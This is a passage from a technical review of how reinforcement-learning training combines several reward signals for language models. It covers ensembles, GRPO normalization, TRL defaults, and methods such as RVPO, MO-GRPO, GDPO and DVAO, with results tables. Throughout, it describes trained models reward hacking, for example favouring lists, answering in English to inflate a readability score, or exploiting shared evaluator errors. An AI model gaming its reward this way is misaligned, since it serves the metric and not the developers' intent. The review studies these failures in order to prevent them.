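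No rule for combining scores helps when every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, because the lowest score is also too high and there is no disagreement to penalize. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list form, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

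### Could the gains come from a changed scale?

Averaging also shrinks the reward. If each of k members has standard deviation σ and every two correlate at ρ, their mean has standard deviation

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If five reward models each have a standard deviation of σ and their scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of 0.77σ. With the KL coefficient unchanged, this shrinkage has the same effect as raising the coefficient by 29%, and a stronger KL penalty limits reward hacking even without an ensemble.

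The best-of-n results cannot come from this, since only the order of the rewards matters there. For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues' published numbers allow a rough check. They trained at several KL coefficients and scored the results with a larger reward model. Changing the KL coefficient can undo a uniform change in scale, so if scale explained everything, the ensemble's lead would vanish once each method ran at its own best coefficient. The table gives the lead on the helpfulness task of the mean of five differently pretrained members over a single reward model:

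| Parameters in each reward model | Lead at the lowest coefficient tested | Lead with each at its best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.57 | 0.32 |
| 770 million | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 0.41 | 0.33 |

With the smallest reward models, four fifths of the ensemble's lead disappears, so a better choice of KL coefficient would have produced most of that lead without an ensemble. With the largest, about a fifth disappears. Reward scale may not explain all of the lost lead, because a more accurate reward also works with a weaker KL penalty. The remaining lead is evidence of a real gain, though the coefficients tested were far apart and the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data.

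Coste and colleagues likewise used each method's best KL coefficient in their main comparison. With noisy labels, the best coefficient was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods, so comparing them all at one coefficient would have put at least one method at a disadvantage.

The variance penalty did worse in a later test. Banerjee and colleagues used an ensemble of twenty to train two language models at five fixed limits on drift from the reference model, and measured how often each trained model did worse than the model it started from. For the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, this happened 64% of the time at the loosest limit with the plain reward and 62% with the variance penalty at λ = 0.1. The gap was about as small at the other limits. Their own method, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides by the variance between members, reduced the rate at the loosest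 limit to 5%. The variance penalty may have failed because most of the variance was offset between members, as in their ensemble of ten, but they did not test this.

### Ensembles since 2025

Newer work has mostly confirmed that shared errors limit how much ensembles help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee different errors on the answers that training finds. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models from different developers assigned to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. This reward rose more smoothly than the reward from one evaluator, but with longer training, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising. Scale may have contributed, because log-probabilities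 have no lower limit, so one evaluator that assigns tiny probabilities can dominate the average.

Researchers now consider the members' units more carefully. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses several scorers to choose among finished answers, and standardizes each scorer's output within the prompt before combining them. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), on filling in missing parts of images, points out that aligning the scales of reward models can still leave differences in variance, and corrects for both. Changing the members' weights significantly affected its results, and removing the weaker members significantly improved them, even though the ensemble became less diverse.

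### Weighting safety rules by their entropy

The same rules for combining scores also apply when each score measures something different, but disagreement then doesn't necessarily suggest an error, as it does between two reward models for helpfulness. A privacy score and a toxicity score may disagree and both be right.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, combine scores on ten safety rules, each between 0 and 1. They weight each rule by its entropy H, which measures how evenly its scores are spread over the possible values:

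weight of rule i = e^(−Hᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ), with τ = 2 by default.

Among the ten rules, those with higher entropy tended to be less accurate at picking the answer people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. On the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the entropy weights performed better than equal or random weights.

Entropy ignores the distance between scores. A rule that gives half the answers 0 and half 1 has the same entropy as one that gives half 0.5 and half 0.6, so the two get equal weights. If they are uncorrelated, the first supplies 99% of the variance of their sum. Favoring low entropy can offset a difference in spread, but only partly. If half the answers pass one pass-or-fail rule and 95% pass another, uncorrelated one, the second supplies 16% of the variance with equal weights and 24% with the entropy weights.

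The theoretical argument for the method also has a gap. Li and colleagues prove that a rule that does not score better answers higher gets almost no weight when the weights are learned from preferences. They call such a rule maximally entropic. But a rule that gives every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 is always right, and it also has the highest entropy possible for two values. The case for entropy weights therefore depends on the measured correlations.

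### Penalizing imbalance between objectives

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply a penalty for disagreement to different objectives during reinforcement learning. Their concern is that a mean lets a very good score on one objective make up for a failure on another. RVPO, developed at Apple, first normalizes each reward within the group of rollouts, which removes differences in both offset and spread. It then combines the M normalized scores Zⱼ with a soft minimum:

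A = −(1/k) × ln[(1/M) × Σⱼ e^(−kZⱼ)],

where k is now a coefficient that sets how strongly low scores count. As k approaches zero, the result approaches the mean, which is the rule of an earlier method called GDPO. As k grows, it approaches the minimum. For small k it is roughly the mean minus k/2 times the variance between objectives.

For example, one answer scores +1 on one objective and −1 on another, and a second answer scores 0 on both. Both answers have a mean of 0. At k = 2, the soft minimum is −0.66 for the first answer and 0 for the second, and 98% of the weight for the first answer falls on the objective where it scored −1. As its last step, RVPO standardizes the combined advantages across the batch, so the penalty's effect cannot come only from shrinking the whole signal.

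Montero and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions, with 5 to 17 criteria for each prompt and a language model judging whether an answer met each one. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with grading criteria. The table gives average scores over five runs with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
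| Weighted sum, then normalize | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum of normalized scores | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

Montero and colleagues had earlier reported 0.261 for RVPO and 0.215 for GDPO, about the same difference. But GDPO has the lowest best score in the table. RVPO leads the method that uses a single overall score by 0.012, which is less than the variation between RVPO's runs. With 7 billion parameters, the best scores of three methods are within 0.002 of one another. RVPO's clearer advantage is that it loses less performance late in training.

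GDPO may have scored poorly partly because normalization cancelled the criteria's weights. The researchers multiplied each reward by its criterion's stated weight, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one, before normalizing. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such factor, so essential and optional criteria counted the same under both GDPO and RVPO. In single runs with 7-billion-parameter models, applying the weights after normalization raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's original 0.204. The same change lowered RVPO's score to 0.078.

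A rule that gives more weight to the lowest score can also give more weight to an unreliable one. The researchers randomly flipped half the judgments on one criterion, which made them uninformative. Under the hard minimum, that criterion's weight rose from 0.9 to 2.1 times an equal share. Under RVPO, it rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 times. HealthBench scores did not measurably change, but the experiment tested only random errors, which were unrelated to the answers' content. If a judge consistently misjudged some feature of the answers, the model could exploit that error.

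## Adding rewards first and normalizing the total

GDPO and RVPO normalize each reward before combining them. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, does the opposite by default. A developer gives its GRPO trainer a list of reward functions, and the trainer adds their scores and then normalizes the total within each group. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page, lists three settings that control this:

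| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 1.0 for every reward | Any list of numbers |
| Order of the two steps | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
| Reward scaling | Divide by the group's standard deviation | Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation, or do not divide |

A developer who supplies several rewards and does not change these settings therefore trains on the GRPO advantage of the total reward R = r₁ + … + r_K, where each rᵢ already includes its stated weight.

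### How closely the advantage follows each reward

Within a group, the advantage is just the total reward, shifted and rescaled. Neither operation changes a correlation, so the advantage correlates with any single reward exactly as the total does. The theorem of Ichihara and colleagues writes this out:

Corr(rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the total's standard deviation, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. Multiplying the correlation by σᵢ/σ gives the effective weight.

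Ichihara and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two simulated rewards that are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Because the rewards are independent, their total has a standard deviation of σ = √(1 + 25) = 5.10, and their correlations with the total are 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The effective weights are 3.8% and 96.2%. A developer could infer almost nothing about a rollout's score on the first reward from its advantage.

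A correlation of −0.2 between the two rewards reduces the first reward's effective weight to zero, because X₁ is then −1 and cancels σ₁² = 1. A more negative correlation makes that weight negative.

The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In a real group, the same formula holds with the group's own standard deviations and covariances, so each reward's correlation with the advantage varies between groups. TRL samples eight rollouts per prompt by default, and among eight rollouts, two unrelated rewards typically show a chance correlation of about ±0.38. If the standard deviations are still 1 and 5, a correlation of +0.38 between the rewards raises the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 0.20 to 0.53, and −0.38 lowers it to −0.19. These swings largely average out over many prompts, but they add noise to the smaller reward's already weak signal.

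### One denominator for all the rewards

The denominator depends on every reward at once. *CorrGRPO* expresses its square as the sum of all the covariances between pairs of rewards, including each reward's covariance with itself, which is its variance:

σ² = Σₗ Σₘ Cov(rₗ, rₘ).

Dividing by a shared denominator doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group. But each group has its own denominator, so a point of any reward counts more on some prompts than on others.

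The three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* shows how much one reward can affect the denominator. Across four rollouts, the third reward has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the total reward's variance of 15.55. The other two rewards each have a standard deviation of only about 0.42, and their correlation is 0.98. The denominator is √15.55 = 3.94. If the third reward had been the same for all four rollouts and the first two were unchanged, the denominator would be 0.83, and each point of the first two rewards would move the advantage 4.7 times as far.

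Correlations between rewards also affect the denominator. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.90 on a prompt where their correlation is +0.8 and 0.63 on a prompt where it is −0.8. A one-point difference in the total therefore changes the advantage three times as much on the prompt where the objectives conflict. *CorrGRPO* treats this as a useful adjustment and keeps it in its method. However, most of the variation in two conflicting rewards cancels when they are added, and the division then amplifies what is left, including errors in the scores.

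### A small penalty on mastered prompts

The weights change most when the main reward stops varying. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and any long answer loses 0.01. The developer evidently considers length a hundredth as important as correctness. The table compares two groups of four rollouts. Each group has two short answers and two long ones.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
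|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.99 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One short and one long answer correct | 1, 0.99, 0, −0.01 | +1.01, +0.99, −0.99, −1.01 |

A short correct answer and a long correct answer differ in advantage by 0.02 in the second group and by 2 in the first. The penalty therefore has a hundred times as much weight on the prompt the model has mastered, where training suppresses long correct answers as strongly as it suppresses wrong answers elsewhere.

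In a group of eight answers with seven correct, the gap between a short and a long correct answer is still only about 0.03. When all eight are correct, the gap jumps to 2.

A smaller penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of 0.001, the rewards in the first group are 1, 1, 0.999 and 0.999, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. The penalty's effect shrinks only when the penalty is about as small as the constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, noticed this cancellation in their training runs. They had no answer key, so they gave +1 to answers that agreed with the group's most common answer and −1 to the rest. They then added a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05 to the majority answers, based on statistics of the model's own predictions, so no majority answer could score below a minority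 one. But when all the answers agree, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and its coefficient approximately cancels. One of their controls replaced the bonus with random scores. By the same arithmetic, random scores also produce full-size advantages in unanimous groups, so that control is noisier than training with no bonus.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability

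p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that records how often a model with 8 billion parameters solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be unanimous. If correctness is the only reward, these groups contribute nothing to training. With a length penalty, they count as much as any other group, because normalization gives every group whose rewards vary an advantage variance of one. If length varied in every group, the penalty of 0.01 would supply about 44% of the total variance of the advantages. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, the share of unanimous groups rose toward 100% as the model learned, so a minor objective would gain weight throughout training.

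In some of those groups, every answer is wrong. *EFRame* (2025) points out that training then rewards wrong answers for being short. It recommends using plain right-or-wrong rewards whenever possible. Another remedy is to discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, as the algorithm DAPO does. With several rewards, this works only if the filter checks correctness alone. A filter that discards groups only when their totals don't vary would keep these groups, because the length penalty makes the totals vary.

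Subtracting the group mean can also make a penalty discourage good answers, even without the division. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which three of six answers are correct and a length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 each to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The three wrong answers stay at 0. The third correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, but its reward is below the group mean of 0.255, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely.

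*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) finds the same problem in groups where nearly all the answers are correct, such as 15 out of 16. The mean reward is then so close to the maximum that a modest penalty can push a correct answer below the mean. If half of the 16 answers are long, the long correct ones fall below the mean once the penalty exceeds 0.125. The paper therefore sets its penalty coefficient so that a correct answer of average length doesn't get a negative advantage.

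The extra weight on a minor objective can be useful. Once a model reliably solves a problem, brevity may be the only thing left to improve. The extra weight can also help safety. In the two-score example with standard deviations of 0.2 and 3, safety had an effective weight of 0.4%, but on a prompt where every answer is equally helpful, its effective weight is 100% and training fully reinforces the safer answers. However, because all prompts share the same parameters, a strong push toward short answers on easy problems may also shorten the model's reasoning on hard ones, where the developer wanted length to count for very little.

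### Distinctions that disappear

Normalization also removes information about how much better one answer is than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2 or 1 and 2. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G would give −1 and +1.) An answer that meets both objectives therefore gets no more reinforcement than an answer that meets only one, when each is compared with an answer that meets neither.

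*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalizing a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. In larger groups, normalization preserves the relative distances between answers. With totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the best answer is still twice as far from the worst as from the middle ones. But normalization removes the size of the differences on one prompt compared with another, so totals of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 2 and 2.

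Leaving out the division restores some of this. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that removing the division only slightly increased the number of distinct sets of advantages that larger groups can produce.

The remaining loss comes from the addition. An answer that meets only the first objective has the same total as one that meets only the second, and no later step can separate them. *GDPO* gives an example with three answers that each total 1, where the first two meet one objective and the third meets the other. Sum-then-normalize gives all three an advantage of zero. Normalizing each reward first also gives zero in this example, although *GDPO* states that the advantages would be nonzero. Each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its two normalized values are equal and opposite,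 and they cancel when added.

Some of the lost distinctions may also not be worth keeping. A developer who adds two rewards with equal weights has chosen to treat meeting either one as equally good, and giving those answers equal advantages is consistent with that choice. Having more distinct advantages doesn't make them better either, since adding random noise to the rewards would also increase their number. The case for preserving the difference between a gap of 0 to 2 and a gap of 0 to 1 is stronger, because the developer's own rewards make the first gap twice as large.

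### Difficulty as a hidden weight on prompts

The group standard deviation also weights prompts when there is only one reward. Suppose a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and k of the G answers in a group are right. The standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for this prompt equals σ times the difference between the average gradient direction that makes the right answers more likely and the same average for the wrong answers. Without the division by σ, the update is σ² times that difference. The table shows the resulting update sizes for large groups, relative to a prompt that the model solves half the time. It assumes that the difference has the same length on every prompt.

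| Share of attempts solved | σ | Update with division | Update without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The evenly split prompt produces the largest update in both columns, but division gives very easy and very hard prompts a larger share.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and argues for removing the division. Reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which scales every question by the same factor, but normalizing within each question gives questions different weights that nobody chose. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by σ and also a division by answer length. The experiments removed both at once, and the reported improvements are mainly in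 answer length, so they provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by σ alone.

The two versions also optimize different objectives. Without the division, training raises the average success rate p. With the division and large groups, it raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% on one prompt counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another, whereas the two gains count equally in the average success rate.

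*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it weights each question by p(1 − p). When the model's success rate p is near 0 or 1, a small parameter change barely alters it, so any method that raises the average success rate will make small updates on that question. Whether this is a bias depends on what counts as neutral. Dr. GRPO counts a one-percentage-point gain the same on every question, but it does not learn equally fast from every question.

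Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups on the Big-Math problems, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without division and 24.7% with it. The share from prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. With groups of eight, the share from the extreme prompts rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, partly because so many of those groups have all correct or all incorrect answers and contribute nothing.

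The bias is also limited in small groups. In a mixed group of eight, σ is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by σ can favor one such group over another by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) also calculates this limit.

Extra weight on hard prompts can be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single parameter that determined its success rate. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. Since σ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so at equal learning rates some of the difference would come from larger steps. The simulated prompts also shared no parameters, so progress on one could not help or harm another as it can in a language model.

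### Dividing by the group or by the batch

Rewards with finer gradations have no such limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studied a language model that recommends lists of items, where the reward for an item was the fraction of people who had named it. If one list in a group contains an item that 1 person in 40 named, and the other lists match nothing, the group's standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it gives the list the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. In one run with this reward, a model with 3 billion parameters drifted abruptly after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. The model kept improving when the researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. They regard the failure as a worst case. Another model trained normally with group scaling, and even benefited from it, once they controlled the length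 of its lists.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. When correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, normalizing with the group's mean and standard deviation gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than normalizing with the batch's. When they changed the rewards to 1 and −1, batch normalization worked well again, and they concluded that normalization is sensitive to the scale of the reward.

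That explanation conflicts with their own formula. Changing 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles every reward and subtracts 1. Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation removes both changes, so the advantages should be identical. The difference must have come from something else, such as another part of the training code or chance variation between runs.

Their other tests fit the arithmetic better. On easy problems, nearly all the answers soon earned the same reward, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it destabilized training. Training was more stable and effective without the division. On hard problems, the rewards kept varying and the division made little difference. The most reliable combination subtracted the group's mean and divided by the batch's standard deviation, as TRL's batch setting does. All these runs used correctness as the only reward, so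 they do not test the balance between objectives.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* comes closer to such a test. With a bonus for diverse answers, training in a simplified setting settles on a fixed split of probability between two answers. Dividing by the group standard deviation shifted the predicted split by up to 0.19, and the shift did not steadily grow or shrink with group size. Trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted split for groups of four and eight, so the choice of denominator changed both what the models learned and how quickly.

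Dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes the hundredfold jump in the length penalty's effect. If a batch consists of the two groups of four in the earlier table, its standard deviation is 0.43, and a short correct answer's advantage is 0.02 higher than a long correct one's in both groups. Without the division, the difference is 0.01 in both, but Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. Neither choice increases the relative influence of a reward that varies little within a group. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98 under all three scaling settings, because the rewards are added before scaling.

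## Normalizing each reward before adding: methods and conflicting results

Once GRPO has added the rewards together, no later scaling can change the balance between them. The obvious fix is to scale each reward before adding. Ichihara and colleagues did this in 2025 with MO-GRPO, as did Liu and colleagues at Nvidia in 2026 with GDPO. Two later methods, DVAO and CorrGRPO, also change how GRPO handles several rewards, but without changing the balance between them. Each of the four methods beats GRPO in most of the tests in the paper that introduced it. In other researchers' experiments, the results of normalizing each reward have ranged from small gains to a model that solved fewer problems than before training.

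### What each method changes

MO-GRPO standardizes each reward within the group of rollouts,

Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ,

where μₖ and σₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k. The advantage is the plain sum of the Aₖ. GDPO multiplies each Aₖ by a stated weight wₖ before adding, then standardizes the sums over the whole batch so that extra rewards don't enlarge the updates. With two rewards and equal weights, each reward has an effective weight of 50% in any group where both vary, whatever their spreads and (unless they are exact opposites) their correlation. With three or more rewards, correlation matters again. Rewards that rise together count for more than one that stands apart, as teaching and administration did in the dean's ratings.

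Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, start from the same standardized rewards but weight each one by wₖσₖ:

A = Σ wₖσₖAₖ / Σ wₖσₖ.

Substituting Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ)/σₖ cancels σₖ in the numerator:

A = Σ wₖ(rₖ − μₖ) / Σ wₖσₖ.

The numerator is now the weighted total reward minus its group mean, as in GRPO. Only the denominator differs, since DVAO adds up the rewards' separate standard deviations and GRPO takes the standard deviation of the total. Jiang and colleagues describe DVAO as giving more weight to rewards with higher variance. It does so compared with GDPO, but the balance between rewards within a group is the same as in GRPO.

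CorrGRPO keeps the same numerator and divides by √(Σₗ Σₘ ρₗₘ), where ρₗₘ is the correlation between rewards l and m, and ρₗₗ = 1. With a single reward the denominator is 1, so the method becomes GRPO without the division. An appendix to *CorrGRPO* proves that, ignoring any KL penalty, each group's gradient changes only in length.

The table compares the methods using the length penalty of 0.01 and the same two groups of four answers as in the previous section. In one group every answer is correct, and in the other only one short and one long answer are. Each entry is a gap in advantage before GDPO standardizes over the batch.

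| Method | Short over long, all correct | Short over long, mixed group | Correct over wrong, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Normalize, then sum, with the 0.01 inside the reward | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Normalize, then sum, with a weight of 0.01 applied afterwards | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| DVAO | 2.00 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.71 |

If the 0.01 weight is part of the reward, normalization cancels it, as it did in the medical runs with RVPO. Length then counts as much as correctness, and a long correct answer gets the same advantage as a short wrong one. If the developer scores length as 0 or 1 and applies the 0.01 weight after normalizing, length counts a hundredth as much as correctness in the mixed group and gains no extra weight on the prompt the model has mastered. DVAO keeps GRPO's hundredfold jump because its denominator shrinks to the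 penalty's standard deviation when only the penalty varies. CorrGRPO removes the jump, but its advantages depend on the raw scale of the rewards.

CorrGRPO keeps the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts where the objectives conflict, while DVAO removes it. For example, if two rewards each have a standard deviation of 1, DVAO divides their total by 2 regardless of their correlation.

### A readability reward that outweighed translation

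Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on an artificial problem with 50 possible actions, each with a hidden value. Each of three rewards equaled that value plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and a tenth of the first reward was also subtracted from the second. MO-GRPO found good actions sooner than GRPO did, with or without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But the test is a nearly ideal case for normalization. The objectives don't really conflict, since the same action is best on average under all three rewards, and the first reward's extra spread is only noise. By their formulas, if the policy picks actions at random, the advantage's correlation with the hidden value is about 0.30 for GRPO and about 0.91 for MO-GRPO.

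Translation from English to Japanese was a more realistic test. One reward measured translation quality, the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read, and both had equal weights. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting model. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Method | Translation quality | Readability | Wins against the starting model |
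|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability scores varied more than translation quality scores in the training runs the paper plots, so they largely determined GRPO's advantages. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to answer in English. One English answer scored 0.99 for readability and still 0.57 for translation quality.

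MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the other two starting models, at 76.8% and 88.8%. The 88.8% is hard to interpret because both average rewards barely changed during training (from 0.67 and 0.66 to 0.67 and 0.67), so the judge must have preferred something that these averages do not measure.

A further experiment, on translation into Chinese, makes the case for normalizing each reward before adding look weaker. With the original rewards, the Llama model trained with GRPO wrote 68.7% of its answers in a language other than Chinese and had a win rate of 33.2%, compared with 5.6% and 71.7% under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the readability reward for text that was not Chinese. The win rates became 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for MO-GRPO, so the penalty cut MO-GRPO's lead from 38.5 points to 2.5, although each method still normalized at the same step as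 before.

In a third task, a reward model that tends to favor long answers conflicted with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for objectives that conflict. It could equally mean that training achieved nothing, since two equally weighted rewards that pull in opposite directions mostly cancel.

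### GDPO on tool calls, mathematics and code

The tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues used a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1, with four rollouts per prompt. The table shows averages over five runs for the smaller of two Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
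| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

In the mathematics experiments, a response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. On AIME, a hard competition, they scored 29.4%, 53.1% and 56.9% with GDPO, compared with 23.1%, 50.2% and 54.6% with GRPO. All six scores were below those of the starting models, which wrote far longer answers. Across five test sets and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in four. It produced fewer answers over the token limit in all 15.

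GDPO's consistent advantage on length may arise because per-reward normalization gives more weight to a limit that is rarely broken. The models learned the length limit within about 100 steps, after which overlong answers were rare. If one answer in a group of 16 is too long, the standard deviation of the length reward is 0.25, and per-reward normalization puts that answer 4 points below the others. If half the answers are correct, a correct answer gets about 1.9 points more than a wrong one. The length limit therefore counts about twice as much as correctness in that group under GDPO, while the two count equally under GRPO with the same stated weights.

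The results for code fit this explanation. When the rewards were the share of tests passed and a length limit, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four test sets. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates of GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.7 points. GDPO's advantage was now in length and errors. On one test set, it cut overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8% and programs with errors from 3.9% to 2.5%.

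### Why the format disappeared

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% for correct format to instability after the division was removed. The arithmetic suggests a more specific explanation, but their experiments do not test it.

Since the division leaves the balance within a group unchanged, the difference between 76% and 0% must come from how much each group counts relative to the others, or from the overall size of the updates. Suppose one answer in a group of four has the correct format. If all four are equally correct, the format reward puts that answer 2.0 points ahead with the division and 1.0 without it. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5 and is unrelated to format, the lead is 0.63 with the division and still 1.0 without it. The division therefore roughly triples the weight of groups whose answers are all equally correct, relative to the other groups, and in those equally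 correct groups format alone decides which answers training reinforces.

At the start of training, few groups provide a signal for learning the format. If each answer has a 4.7% chance of being correctly formatted, only about 18% of groups of four contain both correctly and incorrectly formatted answers. Losing much of the signal from some of these groups could matter a great deal.

But a weak signal would have left format compliance near 4.7%, whereas it fell to zero. Formatted answers may have scored more than 1 point lower on correctness than the rest, which would outweigh the point they earned for format. Or the model may have settled on a style that omits a required field while learning correctness. After that, no sampled answer would earn the format reward, so training could not restore the format. Correctness rose as high without the division as under GDPO, so good tool calls evidently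 did not require the full format.

The tool-calling runs of Jiang and colleagues are consistent with both possibilities. When they trained on accuracy alone, the rate of correct format stayed at 5.6% in one Qwen model and at 0% in another. GRPO without the division gave results similar to training with no format reward. Logging how often correctness is constant within a group would help test the explanation. Ruling out the size of the updates as a cause would also help, since undivided advantages on a scale six points wide can be several times larger than usual.

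### The run in which GDPO collapsed

Jiang and colleagues compared all the main options under one setup. Their mathematics rewards closely resemble Nvidia's, with 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each cell gives average accuracy, followed by the percentage of answers that met the length limit (for mathematics) or the format (for tool calls):

| Method | Math, 4B model | Math, 8B model | Tools, 3B model | Tools, 7B model |
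|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8 / 90.4 | 33.3 / 94.3 | 36.1 / 5.7 | 47.8 / 0 |
| GRPO on accuracy alone | 39.9 / 77.8 | 52.6 / 63.5 | 36.6 / 5.6 | 52.3 / 0 |
| Sum, then normalize | 39.0 / 96.4 | 46.3 / 98.7 | 51.0 / 60.5 | 58.4 / 76.4 |
| Normalize, then sum | 38.8 / 96.2 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 44.3 / 68.0 |
| GDPO | 13.4 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 60.1 / 68.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 / 99.9 | 47.5 / 99.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

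In mathematics, GDPO halved the accuracy of both starting models. Normalize-then-sum came within a point of sum-then-normalize, so apart from GDPO, the order of the two steps made almost no difference. As the paper describes the methods, GDPO differs from normalize-then-sum only in its last step, which standardizes over the batch. The weights were equal for every method.

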